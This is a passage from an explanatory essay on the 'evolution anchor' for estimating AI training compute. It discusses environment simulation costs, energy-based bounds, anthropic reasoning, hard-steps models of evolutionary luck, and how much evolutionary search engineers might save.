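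| 10^12 FLOP/s for each 10-by-10-meter plot | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 | 1.5 |
| 10^11 FLOP/s for each of 10^21 worms | 10^32 | 10^48 | 10^7 |
| One operation per atom per second | 10^44 | 10^60 | 10^19 |

All the rows could describe the same planet, but they differ in how much of its detail natural selection is assumed to need. Intelligence evolves where better decisions lead to more offspring, so a simulated world has to reward good decisions and punish bad ones in enough different ways. Simulating detail that never affects which animals reproduce wastes computation. The position of each atom in a rock almost certainly has no such effect, but the way a scent spreads through water may. The only known way to settle such cases is to run the search and see whether intelligence appears.

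### Whether a simpler world would be enough

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. They pointed out that AI programs were already developing in abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics and simple game tournaments. A developer could design an environment to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, whereas nature also rewards fast instinctive reactions and finely tuned eyesight. They thought it plausible that an adequate test of an organism's competence would take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole natural lifespan. In that case, simulating the environment would add little to the total computation, and simulating the brains would take less computation too.

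They also considered a skeptic who insists that general intelligence can evolve only in something close to the ancestral environment. Simulating such an environment would require far more computation than simulating an abstract one, and simulating it accurately down to the smallest particles would be infeasible. The skeptic might try to avoid simulating physics by giving the creatures robot bodies in the real world, where evolution originally took place. But then evolution would have to run in real time, and important developments might take millions of years to repeat, even if engineers could build robots that survive and reproduce in the wild.

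Cotra reached a similar view of the environment. For a system that works only with text, code, images, audio and video, the environment is a stream of data and takes very little computation. She thought, though not confidently, that highly abstract mathematical environments could be rich enough too. Even for programs that play video games, running the player took about as much computation as running the game. If that ratio held in an evolutionary search, M would be about 2. Much of the difficulty of the ancestral environment also came from other animals, and a simulation that includes their brains already includes the computation for that part.

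Go shows how demanding a simple environment can be. Simulating the board takes almost no computation, but a program that plays against copies of itself faces a better opponent every time it improves. Recorded data can't provide this kind of challenge because it can't respond when a learner tries something new. However, a program can become superhuman at Go without learning to do anything else, so Go supports the claim that simple environments can produce great skill but is much weaker evidence that they can produce general intelligence.

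Ahuja and Schmidt tried to answer the two questions Sempere had left open: what is the least detailed world in which natural selection could still produce intelligent life, and how much computation would it take? They gave up after about 20 hours, having found problems with several ways to simplify the world. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and organisms, and so fewer mutations. A sealed-off region would still depend on conditions outside it. Skipping the periods when nothing important happened requires knowing which periods those were. They also noticed that any answer would reflect what people think evolution could have managed with, whereas the evolution anchor is meant to rely on what evolution actually used.

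This is a problem for the evolutionary argument. A developer who copies nature closely can rely on a process known to have worked, but M is then unknown and possibly enormous. Designing an abstract world instead avoids most of that computation, but the developer has to know which features of the real world mattered. The reduction in computation then belongs in G, the gain from engineers' cleverness, and the case for it has to rest on evidence about engineering.

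### The space of possible brains

Lin's objection about architectures would apply even if simulating the environment took no computation. An architecture specifies what kinds of units a network has, how they connect and how they change. A search space is the set of designs a search can reach. Evolution searched among brains that DNA can encode and embryos can grow. A developer has to define a search space before searching, and Lin argued that nobody knows how to define one like evolution's.

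Ahuja and Schmidt quote Lin's review on several ways in which brains differ from the artificial networks of 2020. Brains have much more complicated wiring, with signals running both forward and backward, and some theories of intelligence give this interplay a key role. The rules by which a brain's state changes from moment to moment also seem more complicated. A brain's architecture can change during an animal's life, whereas designers usually fix an artificial network's architecture before training.

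How much computation a search needs depends on the space of designs it covers. A space that is too narrow may contain no intelligent design, while the search may never reach the good designs in one that is too wide. Lin suggested estimating the size of a space that includes the brains evolution produced, then calculating what various search methods would need to find a human-like brain in it. An exhaustive search would give an upper limit too high to be useful. A design with only 1,000 yes-or-no choices has about 10^301 variants, so even one operation for each would take far more than 10^41 FLOP. Whether a developer's search space contains paths of small improvements like those evolution followed depends on how the program represents its designs. If Baum is right about the genome, finding a good representation may itself take a long search.

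The strength of the objection depends on how unusual the brain's design is. In the comments on *a review of the bio anchors report*, one commenter described the dispute as a difference in starting assumptions. By this account, Lin thought it about 50 percent likely that the brain depends on a special architecture that lies outside the space of current algorithms and that developers wouldn't find by imitating evolution either. Cotra put the figure at about 10 percent, and the commenter thought even 5 percent was generous, given the history of AI progress. Lin agreed with this description and added that people who expect a lot of such "special sauce" may be basically unmoved by calculations like Cotra's. No one in the exchange offered a way to measure it. Unlike the computation needed to simulate an environment, this uncertainty can't be expressed as a number of FLOP, because a search in the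 wrong space fails however much computation it uses.

### A check from the energy Earth receives

A different kind of estimate avoids counting animals altogether. Computation requires energy, so the energy that reached Earth limits how much computation could have taken place there. The link between the two is the Landauer limit, the least energy that a physical system must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

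minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

where

- k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin;
- T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins;
- ln 2 is about 0.69.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This reduces the disorder in the memory, so disorder in the surroundings has to increase by at least as much, which happens when they absorb heat. Erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at 300 kelvins, about room temperature, and at least 3 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of deep space. A computer that never erased anything could avoid the limit in principle, but ordinary computers erase bits constantly.

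Ege Erdil used this limit to derive the figure of 10^45 FLOP. He started with an energy budget for Earth of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which is roughly the sunlight that the planet absorbs. At the 3-kelvin limit, this would pay for about 10^47 bit erasures a year. Ahuja and Schmidt list the reductions that Erdil then made:

| Reason for the reduction | Divide by |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 10^2 to 10^3 |
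| Real physical systems are far less efficient than the limit | 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Most of Earth's energy does not go into evolution | 10^2 to 10^3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, not 3 | 10^2 |

Together these reductions remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. With the full range of reductions, the total could be 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

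Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this estimate by replacing the theoretical limit with human efficiency. They divided a human brain's energy use by the FLOP it performs, then did the same for the whole body, using a person's daily calorie intake. They reasoned that human efficiency should give an upper bound because an average joule of sunlight produces less computation than a joule in a person, since much sunlight is reflected or only warms the air. The upper bounds were 6 × 10^40 FLOP with the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 with the body's, both slightly below the evolution anchor. Their best guesses were about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

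The switch to the brain's efficiency cannot explain most of the drop from 10^45. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. The Landauer limit at 300 kelvins allows 7,000 to 70,000 times more, if a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which is close to the factor of 10^4 to 10^5 that Erdil had already allowed for inefficiency. At the brain's efficiency, the whole energy budget for a billion years, 4 × 10^33 joules, would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Erdil's reduction for energy that does not go into evolution lowers this to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45, close to his original answer.

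Getting 6 × 10^40 from the same energy budget requires assuming that only about one joule in three million went into computation. Ahuja and Schmidt's text does not set out the reductions behind their result. A share that small is plausible for neurons, because photosynthesis captures only about a thousandth of the sunlight, animals get a small part of that, and their nervous systems use a small part of what the animals get. But a calculation that counts only the energy used by neurons is another estimate of neural activity. It no longer includes the bodies and other cells that the evolution anchor leaves out, and including them was one advantage of starting from energy.

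The check is also not fully independent of Cotra's method, because both need a figure for the brain's computation. Ahuja and Schmidt note that a report by Joe Carlsmith gives estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain. All else equal, the 6 × 10^40 would become 6 × 10^37 at the low end and 4 × 10^47 at the high end. The closeness of 6 × 10^40 to 10^41 therefore adds little confidence in either number. Erdil's version does not need a figure for the brain, and it is useful mainly because it covers all information processing in living things, not just processing by neurons. If his allowances are roughly right, evolution did not perform vastly more than 10^45 FLOP of computation in any form.

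That limit applies to what nature did, not to what a computer would need to imitate it. Natural processes don't calculate their own behavior. The Moon loses very little energy and erases almost no information as it orbits Earth, but a computer that predicts its path has to do arithmetic at every step. The same is true inside a brain. The most detailed estimate in the previous section put a simulation of a brain's cell chemistry at 10^25 FLOP/s. Even a computer at the Landauer limit, with 100 erasures per FLOP at 300 kelvins, would need about 3 million watts to run that simulation, compared with the brain's 20.

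Ahuja and Schmidt recognized this gap and concluded that an energy estimate probably does not cover the computation needed to simulate the environment. The atom-level estimate is an extreme case. All the energy in Erdil's estimate over a billion years would be enough for about 10^56 bit erasures at perfect efficiency and 3 kelvins. A simulation of 10^60 FLOP would need at least ten thousand times that energy, even if each FLOP erased only one bit. The real atoms went through the whole process on the sunlight that Earth received.

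## Whether evolution on Earth was lucky

The evolution anchor is based on a search that succeeded. If intelligence arises on only one in 10^20 planets like Earth, a developer who simulated one such planet would use 10^41 FLOP and almost certainly end up with no intelligent animals. The correction for luck, L, would be about 10^20, and repeating the simulation until it succeeded would take about 10^61 FLOP.

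Earth's history cannot rule out such odds, because the inhabitants of one lucky planet in 10^20 would see the same kind of history as those of a planet where success was routine. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only worlds with observers get observed. The upper limit may therefore be too low, since evolution on Earth may have used only a tiny fraction of the computation that a search normally needs.

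Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, Earth probably wouldn't have it, so its presence suggests that it is fairly easy to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence because of the selection effect, since intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet however hard that was.

### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

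Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails, each in a separate numbered room. Someone who knows all this discovers that they are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent of people are if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times as likely under heads, which raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101, or about 99 percent.

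The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), which Shulman and Bostrom combine with SSA, treats one's existence as evidence that there are many observers. Before learning their room number, a person should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning the room number then raises the odds of heads by a factor of 100, so the two end up equally likely.

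The two approaches give very different answers about evolution. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether the odds were 1 in 10 or 1 in 10^1000, so human existence is no evidence about those odds. Traits that observers don't need can still be evidence of how common those traits are. If sonar existing on 1 percent of comparable planets and sonar existing on 100 percent of them start out equally likely, finding it on Earth makes the 100 percent figure 100 times as likely as the 1 percent figure.

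SIA strongly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because more planets then have observers like us. If one hypothesis implies 10^1000 times as many such planets as another, SIA multiplies the odds in its favor by 10^1000, enough to outweigh any realistic evidence against it. But SIA doesn't favor the hypothesis that intelligence arises quickly almost everywhere, because few civilizations would then observe what we do, which is that intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear on our planet and that there is no sign of aliens. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not extremely rare. L would then be modest, and the upper limit would still hold.

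Many people find such a strong conclusion hard to accept on so little evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves should become certain that they live in one. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes an alternative without this bias toward large populations. It multiplies the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the probability that a random draw from all observers would select that person. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second by the same factor, so its size cancels out. The paper concludes that life could still be very rare even though it appeared early on Earth.

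Whitmire disputes the selection effect itself in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), a paper on the origin of life. The usual argument assigns life on Earth a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or not, since we already know that it exists. Whitmire considers this a mistake about old evidence. As *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarizes the objection, we should use the probability that applied before life began, which is much higher if life starts easily. That would be right if someone had chosen Earth in advance and then checked it for life. But nobody did, and with enough planets, someone would be making the same calculation even if life were very rare. People who reject SIA therefore need other evidence, from the details of evolutionary history.

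### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that anything similar evolved in other lineages on the same planet. *Convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows come from a line that separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100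 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. If evolving from a worm to this level took extraordinary luck, that luck would have had to happen several times on Earth, although the existence of human observers required it only once.

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution. The brains of octopuses and crows may work in ways that, like the methods of chess programs, cannot be extended to human-level intelligence. These animals also share some of humans' luck, since they all inherited neurons from a common ancestor and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. Less obvious inherited features could matter too. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had.

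No other lineage reached human-level intelligence, so a hard step could still lie between crows and humans. But this is weak evidence of such a step. Humans occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and drove many other species extinct, so the first species to reach this level may usually remain the only one.

Shulman's slides reduce the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a wormlike animal, a hard step separates humans from animals like crows, or the worm's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to build on. The third possibility would be a problem for developers who simulate neurons without knowing which feature made real neurons easy to extend.

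### Why hard steps look equally long

The timing of evolution is a different kind of evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will become uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion, so intelligence took about four-fifths of the available time to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that there is no obvious reason for these two timescales to be similar, because biology determines how long intelligence usually takes to evolve and the Sun determines how long the planet stays habitable.

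Carter considered three cases for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, it should have appeared much earlier on Earth. If it takes about the same time, the match is a coincidence. If it takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter thought the last case was the most likely, which would mean that Earth was lucky.

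A *hard step* is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. Common candidates include the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and human intelligence. Robin Hanson used an analogy with locks to show what a series of such steps would look like to those who got through all of them.

In Hanson's example, people have one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error, and we hear only about those who finish. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. One successful person's times, sorted from shortest to longest, are about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks. The other three are too similar to show which lock was which, although the hardest of those locks takes a hundred times as long on average as the easiest.

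This happens because a lock that takes 100 hours on average is almost equally likely to open in any minute of the first hour. It probably won't open at all in that time, but if it does, the time it takes depends on the deadline and hardly at all on how hard the lock is. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open after 0.2 or 0.3 hours in some successful attempts.

If there are n hard steps, they divide the habitable period into n + 1 parts of equal average length, including the time left over at the end. The lengths are therefore evidence of how many hard steps there were, but almost no evidence of how hard they were. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this. As the expected waiting times grow without limit, the probability of a timeline like Earth's, given that observers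 exist, approaches a positive value rather than zero. Without assuming even the order of magnitude of each waiting time, the paper found a substantial probability that the odds of intelligence evolving on a habitable planet are below 1 in 10^24.

The number of hard steps is easier to estimate, though only roughly. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides a habitable period of 5.4 billion years by the 1.1 billion that remain and subtracts one, which gives 3.9 steps. The same calculation with the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives 12.5. The paper's middle estimate is at least 6. Much larger numbers are unlikely, because with seven hard steps only 21 percent of the planets that succeed would do so as early as Earth did, and with 100 steps almost none would.

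Hard steps are also unlikely to cluster in the recent past. If there were six and the last was human intelligence, the other five would be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is less than 1 percent. The chance rises to about 9 percent for the 85 million years or so since the first primates, and to about 50 percent for the 600 million years that the evolution anchor covers.

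### Whether there were any hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) argue that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had assumed that nothing in particular would delay the evolution of intelligence on a habitable planet, but they reply that Earth was not habitable for humans for most of its history. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed far less.

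One reason to believe in hard steps is that the candidates seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first lineage to make an advance may have occupied the available niche and kept competitors out, or other lineages may have made the same advance and died out without leaving recognizable fossils. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. Then they found an amoeba that had independently acquired similar structures 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them.

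Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any single transition might have been delayed until the environment was right, but argues that this leaves three other facts unexplained. The major transitions are spaced fairly evenly, the typical gap is similar to the time Earth has left, and the universe looks empty. Without hard steps, the first two are coincidences, and the third would require some other obstacle, such as a single all-or-nothing test that almost every planet fails, possibly one still ahead of us.

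*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) offers a compromise by adding environmental delays to the model. Oxygen took about half a billion years to build up in the air after oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved. Complex cells, once they evolved, took another billion years or more to change the planet enough for large animals. If no further step could happen during these delays, which total 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to two or three. Watson still counts human intelligence as one of them, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

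Other changes to the model raise the estimated number of hard steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds disasters that can undo completed steps. Successful planets are then more likely to be ones where the steps followed each other quickly, before a disaster could intervene. Hard steps can therefore come in clusters, and estimates that assume even spacing may be too low.

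*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two hardest transitions were the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. Its explanation of why the transitions were hard is a conjecture, and it doesn't estimate how probable they were. If it is right about language, one of the hardest steps came very late and produced an ability that AI developers want, though developers can give their programs human language instead of waiting for them to invent it.

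If Mills and colleagues are right, L may be close to 1, because a developer doesn't have to simulate billions of years of waiting for oxygen. The developer would still have to simulate the roughly 400 million years after oxygen reached a suitable level, but the evolution anchor already includes them. Watson's smaller number of hard steps can greatly increase the computation needed, because each step must be harder if the overall odds stay the same.

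### How much computation luck adds

If a run is much shorter than the expected wait for each hard step, the chance of completing any one step is roughly proportional to the length of the run, and the chance of completing all N steps is roughly proportional to that length raised to the power N. Ege Erdil, whose energy estimate appeared in the previous section, used this rule to express evolution's luck as an equivalent amount of computation.

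Erdil took the odds from Hanson's model of civilizations that expand rapidly and visibly change the regions they occupy. The model puts the origins of these civilizations around a billion light-years apart, and a region of that size contains about 10^20 planets. *great filter hard step math explained intuitively* argues from the lack of visible civilizations that the odds are probably far below 10^-20 per planetary system. Both arguments concern civilizations that spread through space, so if many intelligent species never do, intelligence is more common than these figures suggest.

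Suppose, then, that a run as long as Earth's history has a 10^-20 chance of success. If a developer makes the run k times as long, the chance becomes k^N × 10^-20. Setting this equal to 1 gives

k = 10^(20/N)

so the search needs 20/N extra orders of magnitude of computation.

| Hard steps (N) | Doubling the run multiplies the chance by | Extra orders of magnitude | Length of run compared with Earth's | Total from a base of 10^41 FLOP |
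|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.3 | 2,200 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 100 | 10^43 |

The rule is less accurate once success becomes likely, but the error is small. If the steps are equally hard, completing all of them takes on average about 4,300 times the length of Earth's history for N = 6 and 220 times for N = 10, roughly double the table's figures.

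Simulating more planets helps much less than running one for longer, because every new planet has to start from the first step. Similarly, if a hundred people each have an hour to pick five locks, each person must open all five within that hour, whereas one person with a hundred hours can open a lock and then move on to the next. With six hard steps, doubling the number of planets doubles the chance of success, while doubling the length of the run multiplies it by 64. A developer could get most of the benefit of a longer run from parallel computers by copying each advance to all the planets, but only if the program could recognize the advance or let the successful organisms spread.

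The small corrections for N = 6 and N = 10 also depend on the steps being about equally hard. Suppose one step takes 10 times the length of Earth's history on average and another takes 5 × 10^18 times. The chance of completing both in one history is still about 10^-20, but a longer run soon passes the first step and then waits for the second, so the search needs nearly 19 extra orders of magnitude of computation instead of 10. For given overall odds, 20/N is therefore close to the smallest correction that luck could require. The fossil record can't settle whether the steps were equally hard because, as the locks show, two steps of very different difficulty look alike on a planet that has passed both.

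Developers can avoid some of the hard steps because, as Shulman points out, people who already have computers don't need to evolve multicellular life. The luck that matters to them is mainly in the evolution of nervous systems and intelligence. If six equally hard steps made up the odds of 10^-20, each would take about 700 times Earth's habitable period, or roughly 4 trillion years. A search that started with the first neurons and had just one such step left would need about 10^45 FLOP at Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s. This is slightly more than the table gives for six steps, because the evolution anchor covers only the last 600 million years of Earth's history. If that one step accounted for most of the bad odds, the total would be far higher. Convergent evolution makes such a step less likely on the path from worms to crows, but it remains possible in the origin of neurons or on the path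 from crow-like intelligence to ours.

Erdil raised a deeper problem with his own solution, which arises if the universe is infinite. With infinitely many planets, some will produce intelligence as long as the odds on each are above zero. The odds could then be 10^-1000 instead of 10^-20, and even with ten equally hard steps, the search would grow by 100 orders of magnitude. Running the search longer is still much better than adding planets, but no fixed amount of extra time is certain to be enough.

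Hanson's model avoids such extreme odds by assuming that expanding civilizations exist and that humanity's date is typical of when they arise. If no such civilizations are close enough for us to observe, we can infer from the empty sky that the odds are low, but not how low. SIA would again favor better odds, because better odds would mean more observers in any region of a given size. But Shulman and Bostrom note that in an infinite universe both SSA and SIA need an extra rule for weighing observers, because counting them gives infinity whether intelligence is common or rare.

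## How much of the search engineers can skip

Simulating bodies and allowing for bad luck can only increase the computation the search needs. G, the efficiency that engineers gain by searching more cleverly than natural selection, could make the search feasible. Shulman and Bostrom thought the argument might need G to be as large as 10^30, although their own guesses at how much computation engineers could save went no higher than a factor of 10^25.

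### What natural selection wastes

Natural selection favors whatever leaves more offspring, and intelligence is only one way to do that. Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies in evolution that an engineer could avoid fairly easily. Cotra adds that fitness is a noisy signal and that populations were larger than necessary.

| Source of waste | What happens in nature | What an engineer can do |
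|---|---|---|
| Selection for other traits | Disease, climate and food supply decide most contests | Score candidates only on mental tasks |
| Noisy fitness | A capable animal may die by accident before it breeds | Give every candidate the same tests and average the scores |
| Population size | Food and space determine how many animals there are | Choose the number that uses the least computation |
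| Repeated lethal mutations | The same fatal changes arise in every generation | Learn which changes are fatal and skip them |
| Local optima | A lineage gets stuck where every small change makes it worse | Add more variation, or set tests that get harder gradually |

An improvement in intelligence may fail to spread even when it works, because it can require more energy or delay an animal's maturity. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection also acts on immune systems and parasites, which each have to keep changing just to keep up with the other. A developer can skip all of this, but only with a test that measures general intelligence. If candidates can score well through some trick, selection will favor the ones that use it.

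Evolution also loses good designs to chance. In a standard model of a stable population, a new mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 1 percent still dies out about 98 times in 100, because its few early carriers happen not to pass it on. A developer can instead test a design repeatedly until a real advantage shows.

The savings from smaller populations are harder to judge. Suppose a species has 10^15 members and each letter of DNA changes in one out of 10^8 births. Every possible single-letter change then arises about three million times per generation, including changes that are always fatal. A developer could test each change once, and could also use the result to predict the effects of similar changes, which natural selection can't do.

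But large populations also find rare combinations. In the same example, two particular changes appear together in one newborn about once in 90 generations in the large population, and about once in 90 billion generations in a population of a million. If each change is fatal without the other, the small population needs just as many births to find the pair, so simulating it saves no computation. Small populations therefore save much less computation where evolution depended on rare combinations than where it produced the same changes repeatedly.

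These savings also overlap, so a developer can't multiply them together. For example, removing the noise also removes one reason to keep a large population. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that he cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3 percent, compared with 10 percent in Cotra's forecast. That adjustment doesn't include an estimate of how inefficient the algorithms are.

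### AlphaStar and a fraction of a second of evolution

Cotra instead looked at what AI developers had already achieved. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached a professional standard at the strategy video game StarCraft II in 2019, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra assumed for this comparison that the animals alive at any time together performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, so AlphaStar's training used as much computation as about 0.03 seconds of evolution. If developers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and similar to jellyfish.

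AlphaStar is clearly more capable at what it does. Cotra makes the same point about object recognition and motor control, which natural selection strongly favored in animals and which AI systems learned with vastly less computation. To get a value for G from such a comparison, we have to decide how long evolution took to produce a comparable skill. If it took 100 million years, evolution would have used about 10^40 FLOP, and G would be about 10^17. But evolution never selected animals for playing StarCraft, and AlphaStar can do nothing else. DeepMind also began AlphaStar's training with records of human games, a head start that no evolving animal had. The comparison is therefore good evidence that G is large for narrow skills, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence.

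Nature still does better than engineers in some respects. Cotra cites a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, which found that human artifacts typically cost 10^3 to 10^5 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts and use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. These figures compare finished products, though, whereas G concerns the search for a design. An aircraft may use more energy than a bird, but engineers developed it in decades, while evolution took millions of years to produce birds.

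### How much one trial can teach

Another way to judge a search's efficiency is to measure the information gained from each candidate tested. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to breed, selection has picked one child in eight, which takes three yes-or-no choices. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses this example to argue that selection can add at most three bits per generation to such a species.

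Sexual reproduction may raise the limit. In a chapter on why organisms have sex, the physicist David MacKay's draft textbook *information theory* (2002) models a genome as a string of S ones and zeros, and fitness as the number of ones. The population gains at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but it can gain about √S bits with recombination, which is 10,000 bits for a genome with 10^8 positions.

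The difference comes from how much the children vary. A mutated child differs from its parent in a few places, and once the parents are good, most of those changes are harmful. Recombination shuffles many good and bad positions at once. The number of ones then varies from child to child by about √S, as the number of heads does when someone tosses S coins, so selection has much more variation to act on. As Shulman and Bostrom note, this is a simple additive model. Real genes interact, and a gene that helps in one genome may be useless or harmful in another, so √S is optimistic.

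*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* summarizes a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for a limit on how much information a genome can hold. Yudkowsky started from an estimate that selection supplies about one bit per generation in mammals, while each DNA letter mutates about once in 10^8 generations. Selection could then protect at most about 10^8 letters, or 25 megabytes, from decay. But an addendum to *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that a simulation with sexual reproduction failed to match this limit. In a faster version, the amount of information that selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that were true in general, the entire human genome could be meaningful.

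Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where

- k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection picks both parents;
- N is the number of individuals in the population;
- C is the strength of selection in bits, a measure of how unequal the individuals' chances of reproducing are.

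If only the better half of the population reproduces, C is 1 bit. An asexual search can then gain at most one bit per candidate, and a sexual one at most two. These limits include information about the mix of genes in the population, so a single genome may gain less. They are much looser than older limits because Hledík and colleagues allowed for weak selection on many genes at once. A population under weak selection can gain up to N bits for each unit of C, compared with as little as one bit when selection is strong enough to fix a gene in a single generation. Watkins likewise concludes in *Precision of adaptation* that sexual evolution can transmit far more information than asexual evolution if the genetic code spreads it across many genes.

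Evolution on Earth accumulated far less than one bit of information per life. The nematode count used for the evolution anchor implies between 2 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^31 lives. If a billion species, living and extinct, each accumulated 25 megabytes of unique information, the total would be 2 × 10^17 bits, or one bit for every 10^11 to 2 × 10^14 lives. Nearly all of those lives only repeated earlier tests or removed recurring harmful mutations.

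Eliminating this repetition might not save a developer 11 to 14 orders of magnitude, because the limit is the most information a trial can yield, and trials on a particular problem may yield far less. Suppose only one design in 10^20 works and the rest all fail in the same way. Finding the right one yields about 66 bits but takes about 10^20 trials, because there are no partial successes to build on, as in the HELLO WORLD example when only the complete phrase earns a point. Clever search then saves almost nothing. A hard step in evolution could be this kind of problem.

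### Evolution strategies and backpropagation

*Evolution strategies* are a family of evolutionary algorithms that make better use of partial successes. They can train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the network, scores each one and moves the weights toward the alterations that did well. It estimates the direction of steepest improvement, called the gradient, as follows:

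gradient estimate = (1 ÷ (N × σ)) × the sum over all copies of f(θ + σε) × ε

where

- θ is the list of current weights;
- N is the number of altered copies;
- ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn afresh for each copy from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1;
- σ sets how large the alterations are;
- f is the score of the altered network.

The program then adds a small multiple of this estimate to θ and starts again. Suppose there is one weight, σ is 1, and two copies have alterations of +1 and −1. If they score 12 and 8, the sum is 12 × 1 + 8 × (−1) = 4. Dividing by N, which is 2, gives an estimated slope of 2, so the program raises the weight.

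Most neural networks learn by *backpropagation* instead. The program runs the network, measures the error in its output, and works backward through the layers with calculus to find how the error changes with each weight. The backward step takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once, and it gives the exact slope for every weight on the examples used. An evolution strategy gets only one score from each copy, and because all the weights changed at once, it has to average over many copies to estimate the effect of each one.

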